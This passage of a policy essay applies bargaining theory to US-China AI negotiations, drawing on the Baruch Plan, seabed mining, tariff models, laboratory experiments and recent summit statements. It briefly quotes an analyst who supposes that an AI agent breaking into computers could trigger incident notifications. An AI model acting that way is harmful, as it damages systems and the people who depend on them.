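In late December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, just over three years after Baruch's speech. The plan's failure led to an arms race, but not to the nuclear war that many people had feared. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

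Better forecasts might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cared how their position looked. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his country seemed to oppose any verification. Within weeks Molotov proposed permanent international control through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin approved. The Wilson Center does not take this as evidence that they wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Forty years later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb, which was already under way when the talks began.

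If the leader in AI asked its rival to accept inspections while keeping its own best models, its offer would be similar to Baruch's. Advanced chips could serve the same role as uranium, since a state needs them however much it knows. But the American lead in AI is a matter of months, and the rival already has powerful systems. Accidents could also make an AI race end much worse than the nuclear arms race has so far, even if neither state attacked the other.

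### Mining the deep seabed

Parts of the ocean floor far from any coast are covered with potato-sized lumps of ore, called nodules, that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the 1970s, companies from a few industrial states hoped to mine them. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, these states argued that anyone could mine the deep seabed, just as anyone could fish on the high seas. Developing states argued that mining without an international agreement would be illegal, citing a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that the seabed was the common heritage of mankind.

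Both sides therefore expected that without a deal a few states would mine on their own, but they disagreed about whether those states had a right to do so. That dispute also affected how much mining alone was worth. Suppose that a deal is worth 100 units, and that without one the industrial states could earn 40 by mining alone while the developing states would get nothing. If the two sides split the remaining 60 equally, the industrial states would get 70 units from a deal. But if banks refused to lend to companies whose claim to a site might not stand up in court, mining alone would be worth nothing, and the split would be 50/50. The developing states could therefore weaken the industrial states' fallback without using force if they could make investors doubt those claims.

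The United States tried to improve its no-deal outcome. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the government to license American companies to explore the seabed, but not to mine it commercially before 1988. West Germany, Britain, France and Japan passed similar laws over the next two years.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the conference adopted in 1982, was closer to what the developing states wanted. An International Seabed Authority would control mining. A company applying for a site would have to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for developing states or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology elsewhere. The convention also limited production, to protect countries that mined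 the same metals on land, and allowed a later conference to change the mining rules for every member if three-quarters of the members supported the change.

The conference had tried to work by consensus, but the United States asked for a vote and lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) explain in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* how a strong fallback can hurt a party in a vote. A party with a stronger fallback gets more from the deal if everyone must agree, but if a majority is enough, the others may leave it out because they would have to give it a larger share to win its support. In the seabed talks, unlike in their theory, a losing state could refuse to join the treaty, so the majority could adopt a text without the United States but could not make American companies pay for it.

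Four of the mining states, the United States, Britain, France and West Germany, also signed an agreement in 1982 to resolve overlapping claims. In 1984 they and Japan, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed not to license any site that another of the eight had already licensed. These agreements protected the mining companies from each other but not from a challenge by the rest of the world. Metal prices also fell, so the companies did not start mining.

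The developing states' fallback was a treaty without the main mining states. The 60th state ratified the Convention in November 1993, so it would come into force a year later. Those 60 states, most of them developing countries, would have had to pay for the Authority and the Enterprise without help from most of the largest economies, and with no mining income to share.

In 1994, before that happened, states negotiated an agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the power to change the rules without a state's consent. Governments no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and the Enterprise would start through joint ventures. The agreement also guaranteed a seat on the Authority's council to the country with the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which was the United States. The developing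 states kept the principle of common heritage, the Authority and the reserved sites.

Neither side had predicted its no-deal outcome well. Mining outside the treaty turned out to be worth very little, as did a treaty without the mining states. If mining had become worthless to both sides, the formula would give an even split, but the 1994 changes mostly favoured the industrial states, perhaps because they could go without a treaty for longer. The end of the Cold War had also made many governments more sympathetic to markets, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from bargaining power.

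The United States has still not joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, including for areas outside national jurisdiction, and China called this a violation of international law. States therefore still disagree about whether a state may mine alone, a question the agreement was supposed to settle.

Of the three cases, the seabed negotiations most resemble a negotiation over sharing the benefits of AI, since poorer states asked for access to technology as well as money. They also suggest that leading companies will resist compulsory transfers. Delay did little harm because the nodules stayed on the seabed while the diplomats argued, but the starting position would keep changing during a stalemate over AI.

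### Tariffs

When talks on lowering tariffs fail, the existing tariffs usually stay in force. But a government may also threaten to raise them, and its rivals may retaliate until there is a trade war.

In *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data*, Ossa (2014) calculates how much this choice matters. He divides the world into Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Japan, the United States and everyone else, and uses 2007 data on 33 industries. In his model, each government sets tariffs to raise its people's real income, with extra weight on politically powerful industries.

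A government that raised tariffs alone, without retaliation, would set them at about 62% on average and gain 1.9%, while the others would lose an average of 0.7% each. If every government did the same, tariffs would average 63% and governments would lose an average of 2.9%. No government could then gain by changing its own tariffs alone, so a trade war is like the race that follows when neither state slows down.

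Ossa then lets the governments negotiate from three starting points. They gain an average of 3.6% if the talks start from a full trade war, 0.5% if they start from existing tariffs and 0.2% if they start from no tariffs. Most of the 3.6% gain is recovery from the trade war. A government that lost 2.9% and then gained 3.6% would be only about 0.6% better off than under existing tariffs.

The benefits differ widely between governments, which the average doesn't show. Ossa uses a rule under which every government gains the same percentage over its starting point, which is in the spirit of Nash's solution but closer to the equal-gains rule. The table combines each government's loss in a trade war with its 3.6% gain from the talks that follow, to show where it would end up compared with existing tariffs.

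| | Loss in a trade war | Final position if talks start from a trade war | Final position if talks start from existing tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −1.0% | +2.6% | +0.5% |
| United States | −2.0% | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| European Union | −2.2% | +1.3% | +0.5% |
| Brazil | −2.7% | +0.8% | +0.5% |
| China | −3.4% | +0.1% | +0.5% |
| India | −3.6% | −0.1% | +0.5% |
| Rest of the world | −5.3% | −1.9% | +0.5% |

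The United States would prefer to negotiate with a trade war as the no-deal outcome, even though it would lose from the war itself. The rest of the world has the most to lose if tariffs rise because it depends most on trade. Imports make up 27% of its market, compared with an average of 16% for the other six regions. If a trade war were the no-deal outcome, even a successful negotiation would leave the rest of the world worse off than under existing tariffs.

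Governments can use tariffs to transfer gains to each other. If one country raises its tariffs and another cuts its own, the first can buy more imports with the same exports. In a version of the model where governments don't favour particular industries for political reasons, Japan has much to gain from cutting its very high tariffs on rice and other farm goods. In talks that start from existing tariffs, Japan has to pass much of this gain on to other countries, and its wages fall by 9.4% compared with the world average. If the talks start from a trade war, its relative wages fall by only 2.7%.

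These results depend on how easily buyers switch between suppliers. If they switch much more easily than Ossa's main estimate suggests, the average loss from a trade war falls from 2.9% to 0.8%, and the gain from negotiating an end to one falls from 3.6% to 1.8%. The gain from negotiating when countries start from existing tariffs doubles to 1%. The tariffs he predicts in a trade war are not far from the 50% average that economists usually report for the 1930s, but they are higher than the rates most large economies keep for countries outside the normal trading rules. The American rate for Cuba and North Korea, for example, averages 23% across the industries he studies.

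Past failed negotiations fit the milder fallback better. The Doha round of world trade talks, which began in 2001, stalled without causing a general trade war. Like the employers and workers whom Hall and Milgrom describe, the governments continued their existing relationship. But a powerful state can change the fallback. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China responded with 125%. The two governments agreed to cut these tariffs the next month.

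AI negotiators could not do the same calculation, because nobody has data on what powerful AI would be worth to each state. Governments can also try a trade war and resume talks a month later. They could do this with export controls on chips, but not with a disaster from uncontrolled AI or a lead that lets one state dominate the other.

### How people bargain in the laboratory

Economists can change the no-deal payoffs in a laboratory while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do in real negotiations. If the difference rule holds, an extra £1 in a player's no-deal payoff should raise what that player gets from a deal by 50p.

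Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this prediction with volunteers who bargained against a series of opponents. Each time, the computer drew new no-deal payoffs of between 5% and 45% of the sum being divided, and both players could see them. In one game, each player made a single demand, and both got their no-deal payoffs if the demands added up to more than the sum. In the other, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out. On average, players responded to the no-deal payoffs about half as much as theory predicts, with roughly 40% of the predicted response in the first game and 60% in the second.

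Moderate changes in the amount of money at stake did not alter the result. Anbarci and Feltovich also show that risk aversion cannot explain it, but a simple model in which players care about each other's payoffs can.

Players might have ignored their no-deal payoffs because a computer assigned them at random. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), a follow-up with 176 volunteers, had players earn them instead. Each player spent five minutes turning letters into numbers using a key, earning 15p per word. Pairs then bargained over £10. Some players received shorter words, so in about a quarter of the pairs one player earned more than £5 and would have received less from an even split than from no deal.

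The table shows how strongly the players' demands responded to the two no-deal payoffs, as a percentage of what theory predicts.

| | One demand each | Two minutes of free offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player could get more than half without a deal | 27% | 67% |
| One player could get more than half without a deal | 70% | 82% |

Anbarci and Feltovich could rule out that players responded fully in every case but the last. Equal splits seem to explain much of the difference. When neither player could get more than half without a deal, about half of the agreements in the first game and 42% in the second were equal splits. When one player could get more than half without a deal, the shares were only 5% and 8%.

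Many pairs failed to agree, although they had full information and always stood to gain from a deal. When each side made a single demand, 62% of pairs reached a deal, compared with 80% when they could exchange offers. Two states might therefore end up in a race even if both know exactly what it would bring.

Other experiments had similar results. Anbarci and Feltovich calculate that players in a 2007 experiment by Fischer, Güth and Pull responded to changes in the no-deal payoff about three-quarters as much as predicted. In a 1993 experiment by Kahn and Murnighan, the figure was between 48% and 88%, depending on the measure. Players in a 1982 study by Hoffman and Spitzer often split the money equally even when this gave one of them much less than the no-deal payoff, but they bargained face to face and both had to sign a record of the result.

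If states responded to the no-deal outcome half as much as theory predicts, the leader in the 100-unit example would get 57.5 units instead of 65 when the alternative is a race, and 52.5 instead of 55 when it is a frozen status quo. The leader's share would then differ by 5 units, not 10, depending on which of these is the real no-deal outcome.

There are reasons to expect states to respond more strongly. Their negotiators are professionals who must justify the result at home, and the stakes are much larger than £10. Two strangers can easily see what an equal split of £10 is, but two governments might disagree about what counts as equal. A 50/50 division between the United States and China would give each American about four times as much as each Chinese citizen. If the leading state expected to get more than half the value of a deal without any agreement, an even split would be ruled out,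 as it was for the players who responded most. We can learn little about catastrophe from these experiments, because no player could end up with less than nothing.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

The seabed miners would not be forced to hand over their technology, but the leader in a technology might choose to share some of it if that kept a rival from competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models such a bargain between two states developing AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power if they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

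In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough to transformative AI, which benefits the winner in every later period and harms the loser. Until then, the states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps all the benefit of those only it has.

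Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing permanently.

Suppose each discovery is worth 0.9 units per period, a figure from one of Stafford and Trager's examples, and that the leader has 12 discoveries and the follower 10. Each state gets 0.45 units from each of the 10 discoveries they both have, and the leader gets 0.9 from each of the 2 that only it has. The leader therefore gets 6.3 units per period and the follower 4.5. If the leader makes another discovery and keeps it secret, it gets 7.2. If it also shares an older one, it gets 6.75 and the follower gets 4.95. Sharing reduces the leader's payoff by 0.45 units in every later period, but the leader avoids the follower's accidents and is certain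 to reach the breakthrough first.

The leader could offer money instead, but the follower would have little reason to trust the offer. As the leader pulled further ahead, the follower would lose its ability to resume the race, and the leader would no longer have a reason to pay. A single payment at the start would not work, because the follower could take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the follower close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep the bargain.

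The no-deal outcome depends on how far the follower is behind the leader. If ordinary discoveries are not worth much, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, and the leader doesn't need to share anything. If they are worth more, the follower keeps racing however far behind it is. The leader might then share to prevent accidents, or it might prefer to race because it expects to win. In one example, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the follower would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no bargain works at any gap.

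Higher stakes can make cooperation easier, because a leader with more to lose from coming second will share its discoveries with a follower that is further behind. This may be relevant to the United States and China, but the model measures the gap in discoveries, not months, so a seven-month lead could be too small, too large or about right for sharing.

Stafford and Trager's main real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis of the nuclear bargain that gave their paper its name. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think that help with civilian nuclear technology was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, though they accept that American security guarantees and other factors also mattered. Some critics believe that this help spread weapons technology.

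Most of the countries that accepted this bargain were not competing with the United States or the Soviet Union for first place. China might be less willing to let a rival reach transformative AI first. In the model, the game ends at the breakthrough, so the loser suffers the resulting harm and cannot attack or sabotage the winner. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that no major power would accept a rival's superintelligence, a follower would need a share in the breakthrough as well as the discoveries that led to it. AI is also harder to divide than nuclear technology. Inspectors can check whether a country is enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs, but a discovery that improves an ordinary AI product may also bring its owner closer to the breakthrough.

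## Who gains from describing the no-deal outcome one way rather than another?

The United States and China have not announced any bargain like the one in Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader shares discoveries and the follower leaves the race. By late November 2026 their presidents had met three times that year. Their agreements on AI covered accidents, testing and military decisions, but not how to divide the gains.

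Officials, company leaders and politicians make claims about what will happen if governments do not cooperate on AI. If bargaining over the gains began, those claims would affect what each side thought it could get without a deal.

### What the two governments have agreed

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries agreed to start a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two steps in nearly the same words, but with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". President Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump,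 Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

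The incident channel is also unfinished. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments agreed in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of incidents, but that its scope and operation are still unclear. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

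Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which is in the second tier of Nvidia's products, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

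The word "benefits" in the description of the dialogue is the closest either government's account comes to mentioning shared gains, and it commits the two governments only to exchanging views. Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI.

Chip sales share some of the gains. According to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This would be a little like a leader sharing its older discoveries. But in Stafford and Trager's bargain, the follower stops its own research in return, and China has not promised to do that.

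Agreements on safety can still change the terms of a later bargain. Suppose that a race has a 20% chance of turning into the war in the 100-unit example, in which case the leader gets 61 units in a two-state deal. If an incident channel and human control of weapons cut that chance to 10%, the leader's no-deal payoff would rise from 32 units to 38.5 and the other state's from 10 to 12.5. The leader would get 63 units in a deal. Both states would be safer, but the gains from agreement would fall from 58 units to 49, so they would have less reason to negotiate anything more ambitious.

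### How each side describes failure

People who speak about AI and international politics rarely say what would happen if negotiations failed. They usually describe the danger they most want to avoid, which suggests what no-deal outcome they have in mind.

Trump presents regulation as the danger. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and, according to VOA, vowed not to permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". He called AI "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements and needed watching. On this view, the alternative to global rules is a fairly safe race that the United States is winning. In the 100-unit example with two states, this description of the no-deal outcome gives the leader 65 units, its highest share.

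Trump's objection to global rules is also a claim about the value of a deal. Suppose rules would slow AI so much that a deal was worth 80 units instead of 100. If the no-deal outcome were a race, the leader would get 55 units from the deal and the follower 25, each 10 less than without the rules. If a deal were worth less than 60 units, the two states would do better without one. So a leader that says rules would ruin the technology gives a reason not to bargain at all, as well as a reason to expect a large share.

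Bessent describes failure as losing the lead. He says American companies must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models, which he says hackers are using in cyberattacks. He also thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". If Chinese negotiators believed that, they would expect less from a race and accept less in a deal.

Amodei's proposal that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China assumes that a leader can make the race somewhat safer without an agreement. Suppose that a race has a 20% chance of ending in the shared catastrophe, and that the leader could halve that risk by slowing down a little and still win. Its no-deal payoff would rise from 16 units to 30.5 and the follower's from −8 to 3.5. The leader's share of a deal would rise from 62 units to 63.5, and the gains from agreement would fall from 92 to 66. If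 slowing down also reduced the leader's payoff from a race without catastrophe, its share of a deal would still rise as long as that payoff fell by less than about 3.3 units. A leader that can slow down safely by itself therefore needs a deal less, but would still gain a lot from one.

Xi's public statements are about control and access. In Shenzhen he spoke of keeping AI under human control, which implies that failure would be dangerous for everyone. A year earlier, at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation and said that AI should be a "public good" that benefits people in all countries, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The failure he had in mind there was presumably that a few countries would keep the benefits.

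Xi describes something more like a frozen status quo when he addresses the United States. At the White House he called for "moderate competition" and manageable differences, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). In Shenzhen he said the two sides should keep disagreements they cannot resolve immediately from escalating. Xinhua's account of that meeting contains no proposal to slow the development of AI. The follower would get 45 units in a deal if the alternative were an impasse in which both sides kept their present positions, compared with 35 if the alternative were a race.

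But China's government also makes threats, at least about trade. Besides the commerce ministry's warning over chips, China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was suspended only until late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China should not reimpose its controls on rare earths, because that would destroy the trade truce. If she is right, carrying out such a threat would hurt China too.

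Some people in the leading country describe failure to reach a deal as a disaster that no state would win. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. In an essay published on 22 November, he wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He did not call for a halt, but he wrote that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, shared the essay, and VOA quotes her as saying that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence.

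Ansari was calling for an American law, not a treaty. If the United States paused alone and this cut its payoff from a race by 10 units, its share of a later deal would fall by 5, unless the follower slowed down too. She may well consider that a small loss if it avoids a catastrophe. Most people who want a halt are not trying to win a larger share for anyone.

### What changes when a third state joins

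Most countries have no frontier AI, and Xi's appeal to "all countries" is partly addressed to them. To see what they gain from each description, suppose a third state without frontier AI joins the leader and the follower, and the deal is still worth 100 units. The third state gets nothing from a race, because the other two keep their best systems to themselves. It gets 15 units from a frozen status quo, in which it can keep buying today's models and chips. It would lose 5 units of trade in a war between the other two, and each state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, like the others.

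With equal bargaining weights, each state now receives its no-deal payoff plus a third of the gains from agreement.

| No-deal outcome | No-deal payoffs (leader, follower, third state) | Gains from agreement | Leader's share | Follower's share | Third state's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 45, 15, 0 | 40 | 58 | 28 | 13 |
| Race with a 20% chance of catastrophe | 16, −8, −20 | 112 | 53 | 29 | 17 |
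| Frozen status quo | 30, 20, 15 | 35 | 42 | 32 | 27 |
| Shared catastrophe | −100, −100, −100 | 400 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| War | −20, −10, −5 | 135 | 25 | 35 | 40 |

The shares in some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

The leader does best, and the other two states do worst, if everyone expects a race. If everyone expects a catastrophe instead, the leader's share falls by 25 units, of which the third state gains 20 and the follower 5. So the state with the weakest fallback has the most to gain from the belief that failure would be equally bad for everyone. The third state would do even better if everyone expected a war, because it would be a bystander.

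With three states, an extra unit in one state's no-deal payoff raises that state's share by two-thirds of a unit and lowers each of the others' by a third, so measures against one state also affect the rest. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics. Suppose such a rule took 3 units from the follower, which rents chips in those countries, and 3 units from the third state, which loses customers for its data centres. If the no-deal outcome is a frozen status quo, the leader's share would rise by 2 units and the others' would each fall by 1.

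If a rule harmed only the third state, the follower would gain as much from it as the leader would. The follower therefore has less reason to defend the third state's interests than one might think from its speeches.

Under Nash's rule for three parties, the third state's share depends on the strong assumption that if any one party refuses, all three get their no-deal payoffs. But the leader and the follower could sign a deal without the third state, divide the 100 units 65/35 and leave it with nothing. It can expect a share only if the other two need something from it, such as minerals, chip factories, sites for data centres or permission for inspections. A country that makes essential equipment for chip factories might have such influence, but most countries would not.

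Whether the third state gains also depends on its bargaining weight. If the no-deal outcome is a catastrophe, its share is 400 times its weight minus 100. With a weight of 0.2, it would have to contribute 20 units to the deal to avoid the disaster, whereas it would receive 8 if the no-deal outcome were a race. It gains from the expectation of a catastrophe rather than a race only if its weight is above about 0.28. A small state that is desperate to avoid a disaster and has nothing to offer might therefore prefer its negotiators to avoid raising the prospect of one.

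Bringing in a third state also reduces the follower's share, from 35 units to 28 if the no-deal outcome is a race. The follower would still get 35 units only if the third state's support cut the leader's payoff from a race from 45 units to 25, for example by closing markets to the leader's companies. Xi may have other reasons for his proposal, such as China's standing among poorer countries, and he has not promised any of them a particular amount. Those countries may not want to choose a side. After the 2025 summit, the South Korean economist Heo Yoon told reporters that few countries believed in a trade order that excluded the United States.

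Nash's formula gives poor countries less if they would get nothing without a deal, so complaints about unequal access draw attention to their weak bargaining position. These complaints can only help them by persuading others that the leader has no right to keep what it would win in a race. Developing states made a similar argument in the seabed talks, when they said that nobody could lawfully mine alone.

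### Who gains from each description

The next table applies these descriptions to the three-state example. For each one, it shows who would gain if everyone accepted it and how it could hurt the people who use it.

| What failure would look like | Who has described it this way | Who gains if everyone accepts it | How it could hurt the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mostly safe race that the United States wins | Trump | The leader, with 58 units | Voters may see any concession to China as a defeat, even one that would make the country safer |
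| A race in which the leader can afford to slow down a little | Amodei | The leader, which needs a deal less | The follower may wait for the leader to use up its lead |
| Continued competition with disputes under control | Xi, about relations with the United States | The follower and the third state, with 32 and 27 units | The leader may not want to stand still, and can go on tightening chip controls |
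| A few countries keep the benefits | Xi, at the 2025 summit | The leader, unless others reject its right to those benefits | It draws attention to how little the other countries would have |
| AI escapes human control and harms everyone | Xi, Wang and Ansari | The follower and the third state, with 33 units each | The side that seems more frightened gets worse terms |
| Retaliation | China's commerce ministry, about chips | The follower, if retaliation hurts the leader more | China might have to carry out the threat and lose the trade truce |

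No row favours every state, because the total is fixed. The descriptions also differ in how much they encourage a deal. If everyone expects a catastrophe, the three states together gain 400 units by agreeing, and even the leader gains about 133. If they expect a race, the leader gains only 13, so it might not think a deal is worth the trouble of negotiation and inspections. A leader that persuades the others to accept its preferred description may therefore secure a larger share of any deal but make a deal less likely.

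### Why a useful description may not work

Suppose the leader claims that a race would give it 55 units and the follower only 5. The difference rule would then give the leader 75 units. If the follower still believes the figures are 45 and 15, it will ask for 35. The demands add up to 110 units, and the states will race if neither gives way. If the follower's figures are right, the leader ends up with 45 units instead of the 65 it could have had. A claim that convinces only the side making it therefore makes an agreement less likely without changing the split.

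The American and Chinese governments may already be in this position. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He told a panel covered by VOA that this complicates any talks on cooperation. Bessent's remark that Chinese chips are many years behind is unlikely to persuade many Chinese officials, who know more about their country's factories than he does.

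A listener should learn less from a claim the more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader's advantage is decisive. If the leader would announce that it was decisive whether or not this was true, the follower's estimate should stay at 20%. If the leader would always announce a decisive advantage when it had one, but only half the time when it did not, the estimate should rise to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%.

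Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing than statements. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for H200 chips because it was building its own supply. A government that passes up better chips than it can make seems to expect its own industry to improve, which supports any Chinese claim to have good prospects in a long race. But Beijing might simply fear depending on a supplier that Washington can shut off. American chip controls cost American companies sales, so they suggest that officials really think computing power will decide the race.

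A government can also weaken its own bargaining position by how it describes the no-deal outcome. If Chinese AI models are as dangerous as Bessent says, a race will do more harm to the United States than Trump's remarks suggest. In the two-state example, if cyberattacks during a race reduce the leader's no-deal payoff by 6 units to 39, its share of a deal falls from 65 units to 62. American officials who tell Congress about such attacks to win support for chip controls could also show Chinese negotiators that the United States has more to lose from a race.

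China has the same difficulty with chips, because the more it protests against the controls, the more it seems to confirm that they hurt. Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the spiral of new controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. If American negotiators agree with her, they will think that China would do badly in a long impasse, whatever Xi says about managing differences calmly. Xi's emphasis on human control could also weaken China's position if it made his government seem more afraid of a catastrophe than Trump's.

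Both presidents also speak to people outside the talks. Trump's remarks about global rules were for American voters and companies as well as for Xi. Schelling's idea that a negotiator can gain by limiting his own options might apply, because a president who has promised never to accept international limits can say he has no room to compromise. But the promise also rules out some agreements the United States might want. Human involvement in military decisions may have been easier for Trump to accept because it affects how armed forces use AI and leaves companies free to develop it. Bessent made a similar distinction when he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

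A claim that benefits the speaker should be checked, but the benefit does not show that the claim is false or that the speaker doubts it. The United States is ahead on most measurements, so an American official who says so is right as well as self-interested. A Chinese official who warns about losing control of AI may be repeating what Chinese scientists believe. Interests can also affect what officials say without any dishonesty, because governments tend to promote advisers whose views suit them.

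Claims that go against the speaker's interest are better evidence of sincerity. Wang works in the leading country, for a company that builds advanced AI, and his description of the no-deal outcome would cut the leader's share in the two-state example from 65 units to 50. He probably means it, though that is little evidence that he is right. A company's interests can also differ from its country's, so a warning that weakens the United States' bargaining position need not hurt Meta.

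Governments could check some of these claims together. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, worsen or prolong a war. The new dialogue could work on such scenarios without negotiating over how to divide the gains. Two governments that had studied the same scenarios would find it harder to exaggerate or dismiss the danger if they did start to bargain over shares.
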